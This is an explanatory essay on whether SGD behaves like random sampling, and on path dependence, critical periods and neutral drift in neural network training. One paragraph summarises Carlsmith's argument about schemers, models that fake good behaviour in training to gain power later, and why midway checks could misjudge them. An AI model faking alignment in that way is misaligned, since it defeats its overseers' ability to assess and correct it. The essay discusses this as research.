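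There are two explanations of why SGD should behave like a random draw. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes the first, which relies on equilibrium. If one adds the right amount of noise to gradient descent and runs it long enough, the chance of finding the network at a given minimum is proportional to the minimum's evidence, roughly its volume weighted by how well it fits. But according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate comes close to the Bayesian distribution only if one sets its parameters suitably. Mingard and colleagues add that reaching equilibrium may take prohibitively long. They think the second explanation, the arrival of the frequent, is the better analogy because their runs stop the first time the error reaches zero, but they say the idea needs more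 work.

The Gaussian process approximation is a weak point in this evidence. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues had reported that it matches finite networks remarkably well, but matching the probabilities of untrained networks doesn't establish that it matches the effects of training.

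In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that a function's probability in random networks can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, according to Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko's *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). Pushing the networks towards a "chaotic" regime weakened this bias towards simple functions and made generalisation worse.

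### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test skips training altogether. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified every training image correctly, a procedure they call guess-and-check. They reported that these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD.

They used a convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, to separate two classes of image. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images. Much larger sets would be impractical, because if a random network were no better than a coin toss, it would fit even 32 images only once in 4.3 billion draws. The network was large enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, so good test performance was not inevitable. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues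 (2024) attribute the result to the way the network's weights determine its function, not to the loss. They could reproduce it with a different loss, but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions.

The comparison with SGD has a serious problem. Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses after rescaling their weights, and said that SGD would do much better without this restriction. Peleg and Hein traced the apparent match between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. These were between −1 and 1, which is large enough to make the outputs large too. Once SGD classifies the training images correctly, the loss and gradient are therefore nearly zero, and training practically stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent from these weights, against 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check.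 From a standard initialisation, it reached 96.3 per cent.

Guess-and-check's results hardly changed between the initialisations, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number doesn't change which class such a network picks. The functions' volumes were therefore practically the same, but SGD's results improved by more than 12 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SGD's path makes no difference. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD tends to find take up only a small part of the volume that fits such small training sets.

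Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training images explained much of the disagreement. They used 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Guess-and-check is hopeless at that size, since random labels for 300 images would all be right once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for counting states that are too rare to find by chance.

1. Start from some network and flip a few of its weights at random. Every weight in these networks was +1 or −1.
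2. Keep a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the flip with a probability equal to the estimate for the old combination divided by the estimate for the new one, up to a maximum of 1. The walk then moves readily into rare combinations and seldom into common ones.
4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands, and repeat with smaller and smaller corrections until it visits all combinations about equally often.

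The slowest case took 645 hours. At the end, the estimates give the test accuracy that a randomly drawn network with no training errors would almost certainly have. For their base network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
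| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three network designs and both image datasets. The decline wasn't always steady. For a deeper network on digits, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Mingard and colleagues' results with 10,000 images fit the trend, as does their finding that a larger training set brought SGD and the Bayesian probabilities closer together. But a gap of 13.5 points is still large, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

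Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, so we learn little about the network from the fact that good solutions have large volume unless we also know why. They regard the large volume as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, which we can define without mentioning the test data.

### Why a large network holds many copies of a small one

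Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data will generalise, provided that a much smaller network could explain the data and there are enough examples. Suppose ten neurons per layer would be enough, and the actual network has 1,000. Only the weights leading into ten neurons in each layer have to be right, which is about 10,000 weights per layer. These include the weights from the 990 spare neurons, which must be near zero so that the spare neurons don't interfere. The other 990,000 weights lead into spare neurons and can take any value.

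If each restricted weight must lie in a fraction 1/q of its range, the copies of the small network fill at least about q^(−10,000D) of the weight space of a network with D layers. This share is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as examples are added. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). With enough examples, the bad networks that still fit fill less of the weight space than the copies do.

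Madhow and Wang's limit on the error is proportional to wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and a depth of five in both, wdWD is 250,000. The guarantee therefore requires well over 250,000 examples, while the large network has several million weights. Their proof also covers training sets with some wrong labels that the network has to fit.

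The theorem concerns random draws, so it doesn't establish that SGD behaves like a random draw. The effect of network size is also unsettled. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that, in a simpler model built from products of matrices, guess-and-check gets better with depth but worse with width, eventually becoming worse than gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference to random networks and that depth made them worse. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider networks did better and depth had mixed effects.

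### Free energy

Most of these experiments compare functions by their outputs, but the same reasoning applies to circuits. By the earlier arithmetic, a circuit that needs ten weights has 10 billion times the volume of one that needs twenty, so volume favours circuits that need fewer weights. Volume can't explain which of the 144 placements of an induction head a network learns, because they all have the same volume.

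Solutions may also differ slightly in loss, so that volume has to be weighed against fit. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, does this with a quantity called the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example at the best point of a region of weight space, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the region's effective complexity. A region's Bayesian probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

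The second term comes from volume. The share of weights whose loss lies within ε of the region's minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. With n examples, weights keep a noticeable probability only if their loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These weights make up a share of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that share is λ ln n.

In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights, so it is 1 for two weights. In the earlier two-weight network with output ab, the minimum is a curve. Making ε a hundred times smaller narrows the strip around this curve by a factor of ten, so λ is only ½, whereas the area around a bowl-shaped minimum would shrink by a factor of 100. Being able to trade one weight against the other therefore lowers λ.

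Now suppose a simple solution has a loss that is higher by 0.001 than a complex one's, and a λ that is lower by 5. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

0.001n < 5 ln n

which holds until n is about 54,500. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss costs it 10 units and the lower λ saves it 46, so it is favoured by a factor of about e³⁶, or 4 × 10¹⁵. With 100,000 examples the cost is 100 and the saving about 58, and the complex solution is favoured by more than 10¹⁸. If the difference in loss were 0.01, the switch would come at about 4,200 examples. Such a switch, in which most of the probability moves from one region to another as n grows, is called a Bayesian phase transition.

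### Common but out of reach

A region can have a large volume and still be hard to reach from where training starts. Schaper and Louis saw this in RNA, where single mutations from one shape never led to certain others, even some that were common overall. Gradient descent also faces obstacles that don't affect random sampling, such as long chains of weak parts.

Mingard and colleagues reply by picturing each function as having a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. They argue that if volumes differ by 30 orders of magnitude, a function that is a thousand times easier to reach than its volume suggests will still be found less often than one with far more volume. This is plausible when one function has much more volume than the others, but it gives no reason to expect volume to determine the choice between two solutions of similar volume. If volume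 always determined the outcome, path dependence would be low, but their results on randomly labelled images suggest otherwise when the bias is weak.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Networks also jump between solutions during training. These jumps differ from Bayesian transitions, which happen as n grows, because n usually stays the same throughout a run. With 100,000 examples in the case above, the complex solution has nearly all the probability from the start, but SGD may still spend a long time at the simple solution if it gets there first. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution is far more probable, but SGD may still go on to the complex one because the gradient of the training loss contains no term for λ ln n.

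Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition in a small network that has to represent six features with only two hidden dimensions. Every jump they observed during training led to a lower loss and a higher λ. If constant terms in the free energy are ignored, the formula predicts a Bayesian transition at some value of n for any such change. Their plots of the free energy suggested that several of the jumps had a matching Bayesian transition. They caution that the formula is valid only for large n, so predicted transitions at small n are less certain.

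The order of the jumps is a stricter test. A Bayesian transition comes later when the loss falls less for each unit of added λ. If the jumps in training follow the same order, the reduction in loss per unit of added λ must get smaller with each jump.

Chen and colleagues examined the hypothesis that jumps in training have Bayesian antecedents. The hypothesis doesn't require every Bayesian transition to show up in training, so a run that stays at a less probable solution doesn't contradict it. Under this hypothesis, someone who knew the loss and λ of every solution could list jumps that might happen, but would need the path from the starting weights to know which ones a particular run will make.

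## The view that starting point and history decide

If a training run's next jump depends on the path it has taken, we can't fully explain a finished network from its weights and loss. Researchers who explain networks by their training history accept that the loss favours useful structures. But they think several structures would often have been equally useful, and that small early differences determined which one the network learned and kept.

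### Explaining a finished network

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra compares research on finished networks with pre-Darwinian accounts of nature. For centuries, Europeans thought a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a devoted host because it fed the chick so eagerly. Without knowing the cuckoo's evolutionary history, they would have found it hard to see that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird.

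A network may not need a neuron that responds to one kind of input, though a researcher who finds one may conclude that it does. Saphra lists other possibilities. The neuron may be vestigial. A later structure may have depended on it, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light. It may have won out over a competitor, as a keen sense of smell can make an animal rely less on its eyes. Or it may be a side effect of training, like junk DNA.

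The usual way to test what a neuron does is to change it and see how the output changes. Saphra objects that such changes put the network in states that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically. In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adds that switching off a neuron can do damage simply because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training. In one language model trained to fill in missing words, a type of internal structure formed just before the model rapidly improved at some difficult grammar. The timing could still be a coincidence, and Saphra accepts that causal claims need experiments.

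Training history can also help researchers choose between explanations of the same finding. In some language models, words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammar have similar internal representations. These models may be grouping words by grammar, or they may only have learned that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra thinks the first explanation is more likely for some models, because they learn relations between distant words more easily when they can build on short, familiar phrases.

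Her interest in early training began when she was a student working with informal social media text. A natural plan was to train first on the tidier prose of the Wall Street Journal. She says that starting with an easy task does serious harm at larger scale, because the model locks into simple solutions. She avoids generalising, because early events that researchers expect to matter sometimes make no difference.

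Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that a science of AI has to explain why training produces a behaviour. They propose measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a property before a run ends, change the course of training partway through, and design a procedure that reliably produces the property. Researchers can already predict the loss well from the size of the model and the computing budget, but they predict most other properties much less well.

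Memorisation is one of the more encouraging examples for this view. Researchers predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Other work found that models gradually forget earlier text unless they see it again. This supports the claim that order matters, but it counts against early lock-in, because the most recent text has the strongest effect.

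Biderman and colleagues defend the need for such a science against researchers who think it unnecessary because engineers keep improving models by experiment and correct bad behaviour afterwards. They answer that these corrections are fragile, since further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. They also warn that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may hold for only one run, so a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs. The history of a run may explain why neuron 347 took on its role, but that explanation would not help us understand the next network.

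### Two circuits competing for the same error

A small early difference can last if two circuits compete to reduce the same error. The chains of multiplied parts from the selection view show how. Suppose two circuits can each supply the same output, and each is a product of three equally strong parts. The parts have strength u₁ in one circuit and u₂ in the other. The outputs add up and the target is 1, so the remaining error is

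e = 1 − u₁³ − u₂³

and the loss is ½e². The push on each part is the product of the other two parts in its circuit, multiplied by the error:

du₁/dt = u₁²e

du₂/dt = u₂²e

Dividing each equation by the square of its own strength leaves e on the right of both. Since 1/u changes at a rate of −(1/u²)(du/dt), this means that

d(1/u₁)/dt = d(1/u₂)/dt = −e

so 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant throughout training.

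If the strengths start at 0.10 and 0.09, this constant is 10 − 11.11, or −1.11. Training ends when the error is zero, and the only strengths that give zero error and keep the constant at −1.11 are about 0.965 and 0.466. Cubing them gives outputs of about 0.90 and 0.10. The stronger circuit's share of the combined output therefore grows from 58 per cent to about 90 per cent during training.

Starting at 0.010 and 0.009 keeps the same ratio but makes the constant −11.1. The strengths end at about 0.9998 and 0.083, and the winner's share is over 99.9 per cent. Smaller starting weights make the competition more one-sided because the stronger circuit has longer to pull ahead before the error approaches zero.

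The result also depends on the number of parts:

| Parts in each circuit | What stays constant | Final shares from 0.10 and 0.09 | Final shares from 0.010 and 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ − u₂ | 50.5% and 49.5% | almost equal |
| 2 | u₁/u₂ | 55% and 45% | 55% and 45% |
| 3 | 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ | 90% and 10% | over 99.9% and under 0.1% |

When each circuit has two parts, both grow at the same percentage rate, so their original split of 55 to 45 never changes. When each has three parts, a circuit's percentage growth rate is proportional to its strength, so the stronger circuit's share keeps increasing.

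Most of this happens before the loss falls noticeably. In the run that starts from 0.010 and 0.009, the strengths at time 90 are about 0.1 and 0.047, while the loss has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. At the start, adding 0.002 to each part of the weaker circuit would have reversed the outcome, but by time 90 it would take more than 0.05. "Early" here means the period before the loss falls, which may be a large part of the run.

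The competition is more lopsided when circuits differ in length. Suppose a two-part circuit starts with strength 0.01 and a three-part circuit with 0.05. By the time the short circuit has removed nearly all the error, the long one has grown only to 0.065 and supplies about 0.03 per cent of the output. Nothing in the training loss would then make the long circuit grow, even if it would have worked better out-of-distribution. This is one way an easy solution could lock a network in, as Saphra describes.

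The example is simplified. If every weight moved by the same fixed amount, as partly happens with Adam, u₁ − u₂ would stay constant and even three-part circuits would end with almost equal shares. The two circuits also do the same job. If each handled some examples that the other got wrong, the remaining error would keep strengthening both. Real circuits can also share parts, so the growth of one may help the other. The parts within a real circuit rarely start equally strong, and the batches add noise. Researchers have measured competition between induction circuits in transformers, but the example alone shows only that gradient descent can turn a small lead into a lasting one.

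Weight decay widens the gap between competing three-part circuits. The small error that remains at the end of training maintains the stronger circuit but not the weaker one, which shrinks to zero. Two-part circuits still have equal percentage growth rates, so both keep their shares.

### What path dependence includes

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, two AI alignment researchers, divide the general idea into narrower questions in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*. They include these properties:

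- Variance across runs is how much networks from different seeds differ, both inside and in how they generalise.
- Distinct clusters exist if the differences fall into a few separate groups. A model might store the fact that apples are red in two neurons in the third layer or in one attention head in the second, but never in any other way.
- Clusters are stable if a run that enters one early stays there. A small disturbance should then fade away, while a large enough one should move the run to another cluster for good, so the results of disturbing it are bimodal.
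- Circuits survive if those learned early keep doing their work in the final model and later ones do not replace them.

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together, but they say they have no proof and remain mostly undecided about how path-dependent training is. There are reasons to expect exceptions. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, every seed learns the same strong patterns in much the same order and keeps them, so variance across runs is low even though everything learned early survives. Variance could also be high without early circuits surviving, if noise late in training replaced them differently in each run.

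Saphra's co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. She worried that one cluster might be an earlier stage of another, in which case some runs were just slower. Saved copies of the weights showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely connected to it as training went on. But some other models moved to the cluster that generalised better, so the clusters trapped only some of the models.

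These distinctions matter when evaluating a model midway through training. A developer might be able to identify a model's goals while it is still fairly simple, but not once it is more capable. Hebbar and Hubinger say that the early result is more likely to hold for the final model if path dependence is high, and that later changes could mean it no longer applies if path dependence is low. They mention that very general circuitry might form late and replace many earlier circuits because it handles more cases with fewer weights.

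What the developer needs, strictly, is for early circuits to survive. Whether other runs would have turned out the same way is a separate matter:

| | Early circuits last | Later circuits replace them |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | A midway check is informative about this run and about others | A midway check can mislead, but another finished run is a good guide |
| **Runs differ** | A midway check is informative about this run only | Neither a midway check nor another run is a good guide |

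A single scale from low to high path dependence covers only two of these four cases, the one where runs differ and circuits last and the one where runs agree and circuits get replaced. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether real networks fit such a scale. They also think high path dependence would make early interventions more effective, but with the drawback that two companies could get different models from slightly different versions of the same procedure.

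The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same issue for schemers, models that would fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, he notes that the path won't matter if SGD strongly favours one kind of model and can reach it from anywhere. Training might produce a schemer first, then gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward, because scheming takes extra reasoning. Or it might turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, because a schemer can have simpler goals. In either case, checking the model midway through training would give the wrong answer about the final model. Carlsmith sets aside the possibility that the path won't matter when he makes his arguments about it, and thinks that most people who discuss schemers tacitly assume that one will appear early and then prevent training from changing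 it.

### Rare outcomes and deliberate nudges

Some readers of Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected much less path dependence. One was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current network designs, arguing that results usually replicate. Neel Nanda, who studies the circuits of language models, pointed out that induction heads form suddenly and at around the same point in training across a range of models. He added that, in his experience, the timing was very sensitive to how the model represents word positions.

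Neither observation settles the question, because two runs can reach the same test score with different circuits, and induction heads can form at the usual point in training in any of their possible positions. Another commenter, Robert Kirk, noted that it would be hard to prove two models equivalent on practically all inputs. He expected some training procedures to be highly path-dependent and others not, in which case developers could choose whether training is path-dependent. Hubinger agreed.

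One commenter took the other side of the bet and described an experiment with a small network, 500 neurons wide, that learned to separate two groups of points. Training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced a different boundary from training without one. When the penalty applied for only about the first 100 steps, the network settled on a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

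The commenter argued that a result can be extremely rare across seeds and still be easy to bring about. Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to a certain solution. Picking out such a start takes about 50 bits of information, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. Someone drawing seeds at random would almost certainly never find one, but a simple change to the first 100 training steps might produce that solution every time.

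The person who had offered the bet accepted this but refused to call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference across the runs the procedure normally produces. This disagreement is about words, but it affects what experiments can prove. In the two-circuit example, suppose every seed gave starting strengths of 0.010 and 0.005. The same circuit would win every run, so comparing runs would suggest that the result was inevitable. But adding 0.006 to each part of the weaker circuit before training would make it win instead. Comparing seeds therefore measures how much runs vary without interference, but finding out how easily a developer could change the outcome requires an intervention.

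Another comment suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. This position seems the most plausible, and it fits the two-circuit example, where the loss always ends at zero.

### Critical periods and ossification

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that changing a single weight early in training can make two otherwise identical runs diverge. In other experiments, researchers have changed the early training data to see whether the network recovers.

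In animals, a critical period is a stage of development when a temporary problem can cause permanent harm. A child whose poor vision in one eye goes untreated may never see properly through it, even if doctors later correct the original problem. Achille and colleagues (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the same effect by blurring a network's training images for a number of epochs (passes through the data) and then switching to sharp ones. They also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. Final performance suffered most when the blur fell in the middle of the early phase of rapid learning, around epoch 30, and later blur had little or no effect.

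A network that learned handwritten digits at a fixed learning rate also had a critical period. The usual fall in learning rate during training, which could leave later steps too small to repair the damage, therefore can't be the only cause. The type of deficit mattered more. Temporarily turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels left test accuracy almost unchanged, so a network can recover from some early disruptions.

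In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), Kleinman and colleagues gave a network two separate inputs, like two eyes. They blurred one at first, then removed the blur and trained for another 180 epochs. The network's units responded equally to both inputs after normal training, but the temporary blur shifted this balance, even though both inputs now worked well and each carried some information that the other lacked. Deeper networks had more severe lasting impairments.

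The two-circuit example suggests why depth might matter. Suppose two pathways start with strength 0.1, but one receives no input until the other has reached 0.5. The late pathway's final share is 30 per cent if each pathway has one part, 4 per cent if each has two, and about 0.1 per cent if each has three. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Critical periods therefore don't require the complexity of biology, or even a nonlinear operation between layers.

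Ossification is a similar idea about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset before fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues asked whether pre-training can harm performance, and used the word "ossification" for weights becoming set so that they adapt less well to new data. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited this as evidence that current training is highly path-dependent.

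Later results suggest that such harm is not the usual outcome. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied the length of pre-training and the amount of fine-tuning data. More pre-training steadily lowered the loss on every dataset except one, which contained the genome of a house cat. But a lower loss does not rule out path dependence, because a network may do well on a new task by continuing to use the circuits it learned in pre-training.

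### How long the effects last

The preprint *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether networks with different histories become alike when later given the same training. The two networks in each pair began with identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

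In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks soon reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still gave different answers for about 3 per cent of the images. Mutlu compared how the networks represented the images internally, using a score that is 0 when two layers arrange them in the same way. The average score was 0.139 when the networks first matched in accuracy. In a separate set of five pairs, it was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, so the networks showed no sign of growing more alike.

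Histories with upright and rotated images had a similar effect, so the difference did not depend on learning separate sets of digits. It also did not mean that one network had lost useful information. When Mutlu trained a new output layer on each frozen network with 500 examples per digit, the average difference in accuracy was only 0.09 percentage points.

One possible cause is that many neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. A neuron that outputs zero on every image gets no gradient, so training can't reactivate it. Replacing these neurons with a type that always passes on a small gradient lowered the final score from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, but five is so few that the evidence is only suggestive. Comparing these pairs with pairs trained on the same task order but different batches would also make the scores easier to interpret, since those pairs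 would differ somewhat too.

Mutlu used no weight decay, which may matter. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the random starting weights in image networks. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, training accuracy exceeded 99.5 per cent at every starting size, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. The gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points with Adam and disappeared with well-tuned SGD that included weight decay.

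They explain this with the two-weight network with output ab, where very small steps leave the imbalance a² − b² unchanged however long training lasts. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance by a factor of e^(−2ληK) after K steps with learning rate η. The noise of SGD also erodes it, to a degree set by η²K/B, where B is the batch size. At a low learning rate, this quantity was only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which is why the extra training made so little difference.

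The same arithmetic roughly matches the effect of weight decay on the image networks. Test accuracy still varied by 17.4 points when ληK was about 0.94, but by less than one point when it was about 4.7. In the two-weight network, the first value would leave 15 per cent of the imbalance and the second less than 0.01 per cent. Das and colleagues conclude that random networks' bias towards simple functions, which is central to the volume view, matters less in practice than the biases that training adds.

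Their measure averages the results for each starting size over ten seeds, so it can't show whether those seeds learned different circuits. Weight decay can also erase the effect of the starting weights' size while preserving one circuit's lead over another, or even making it permanent. In the two-circuit example, it evens out the parts within each circuit, but it preserves the split between two-part circuits and removes the weaker of two three-part circuits altogether. Achille and colleagues likewise found that increasing the weight decay made critical periods longer.

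## The view that some structure is neutral

A network's weights keep moving after its loss has stopped falling. The starting weights and the order of learning may determine which solution a run reaches first, but many other weight settings have the same loss, and the noise of training can move the network between them. According to the neutral view, this movement produced some of the structure researchers find in trained networks, without the loss favouring it.

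This is easy to accept for small details, such as how a function is split between two weights, but harder for whole circuits, because random changes are very unlikely to bring many weights to matching values. Biologists have nevertheless worked out how neutral changes could build complex machinery.

### Complexity that selection did not favour

Arlin Stoltzfus set out the theory of constructive neutral evolution in 1999, and Michael Gray, Ford Doolittle and colleagues later developed it. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, describe five ingredients:

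1. Excess capacity. A cell has a part that it doesn't need, such as a second copy of a gene.
2. Hidden damage. The spare part makes some changes harmless that would otherwise do harm. If one copy of the gene loses part of its function, the other still performs it.
3. Biased variation. Mutations that damage a gene are more common than mutations that improve it, so the harmless changes are mostly losses.
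4. Drift. Some of these losses spread through the population by luck.
5. Purifying selection. If the two copies have lost different functions, the cell needs both, and selection removes mutations that break either one.

The cell now depends on more parts but is no fitter. The remedy existed before the damage, and Gray and colleagues call this pre-suppression. In a more familiar kind of explanation, the damage comes first and selection then favours a remedy.

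Quanta Magazine's *The Surprising Origins of Life's Complexity* describes a test of the theory. Fungal cells have a pump containing a ring of six protein molecules. The ring needs three types of protein in fungi, but has only two types in animals. Joe Thornton and his colleagues reconstructed the ancestral gene of two of the fungal types, put it into yeast and disabled both of its descendants. The yeast survived, so a single protein can do the work of both. After the ancestral gene duplicated, each copy lost the ability to bind to one of its neighbours. These losses did no harm as long as the proteins could still form a ring, but the ring now needs both copies. Even David Speijer, a biochemist who thinks supporters of the theory may push it too far in other cases, accepts this example.

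Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues say that most of the other proposed examples remain speculative. In a similar reconstruction of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, the first step, when two molecules joined into a pair, may have been neutral. But the next step, when pairs joined into groups of four, immediately gave the protein useful new properties.

### How far the analogy goes

Networks have plenty of spare capacity. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched off the attention heads that a small language model used to copy a name, and other heads then did much of the copying. Such backup heads could hide damage the way a duplicate gene does.

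Suppose two heads contribute p and q to an output that should be 1, so the loss is ½(1 − p − q)². At first p = 1 and q = 0, so deleting the second head doesn't change the loss. Any p and q that sum to 1 give the same loss, so noise might move the network to p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. Deleting the second head would now raise the loss from 0 to 0.08, and deleting the first would raise it to 0.18. The network now depends on both heads, although one was enough before and the loss is no lower.

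The claim that real networks go through these steps is conjecture, and backup heads are weak evidence for it. If a network is trained with dropout, a backup head lowers the training loss whenever dropout switches off the main head, so training would select for the backup.

The biological change is also harder to reverse. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains that the process works like a ratchet because a system has more ways to become more complex than to return to its simpler state. The two heads have no such asymmetry, since they can move from a split of 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.4 and back along the same line of equally good splits. If one head weakens, the gradient restores the total but not the previous split. A ratchet in a network would therefore need drift that favours one direction.

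### Why drift in SGD has a direction

The two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)² shows where a direction can come from. Every point with ab = 1 has zero loss. Suppose that training adds label noise, a random error of +0.5 or −0.5, to the correct answer at each step.

Start at a = 4 and b = 0.25 with a learning rate of 0.01. If the answer is too high, one step leads to (4.00125, 0.27). If it is too low, the step leads to (3.99875, 0.23). These steps are exact opposites, so one might expect them to cancel out over time. But both reduce a² − b² from 15.9375 to about 15.9371, because SGD's finite steps even out the two weights a little each time. The noise prevents the error from settling at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking. Meanwhile the gradient keeps ab close to 1. On average, the weights move roughly as follows:

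| Steps | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 |
| 26,000 | 2.84 | 0.35 | 8.22 |
| 100,000 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 2.34 |
| 200,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.00 |

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version of this for networks trained on squared error. With label noise, a weight setting that fits all the data attracts the network only if it is a local minimum, among all such settings, of

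R(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ; w)‖²

where f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for example i. R measures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. For an output of ab the gradient is (b, a), so R = a² + b². Its lowest possible value when ab = 1 is 2, at a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain the movement by separating a fast motion from a slow one. The equally good settings are like the floor of a valley. The noise quickly pushes the network back and forth across the floor. Because the valley is narrower in some places than in others, these movements don't quite cancel, and the network slowly moves towards the wider parts. Its speed along the floor is proportional to the square of the learning rate, η², so halving η means it takes four times as many steps to move the same distance.

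How the network moves along the floor depends on the kind of noise. Li and colleagues also analysed noise that is equally strong in every direction, like the blind mutations in the equivalence results. This noise makes the network wander at random along the floor and also pushes it towards wider parts. With label noise, the random wandering disappears in the limit of very small learning rates, and only the push remains.

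One can object that this change isn't strictly neutral. In the example, the noise keeps ab fluctuating around 1, and the fluctuations are larger where the valley is narrow. As the weights move to wider parts of the valley, the average loss against the noisy answers therefore falls from about 0.136 to 0.126, close to its lowest possible value of 0.125. The change is neutral only if we compare points on the valley floor, where the loss is always the same.

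### What the drift changes, and what it leaves alone

In biology, drift makes separate populations diverge, whereas label noise can make separate training runs more alike. Blanc and colleagues trained small networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, training stopped at the first curve that fitted, and the result varied considerably with the starting weights. With label noise, the networks continued towards simpler curves regardless of their starting weights.

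Drift can also change how well a network does on new data. Suppose the answer depends on only ten of 10,000 input features. For a simple model of this kind, Li and colleagues proved that SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to 10 × ln 10,000 (about 92), while plain gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number proportional to 10,000. Both can fit the training data perfectly, so the difference doesn't show up in the training loss.

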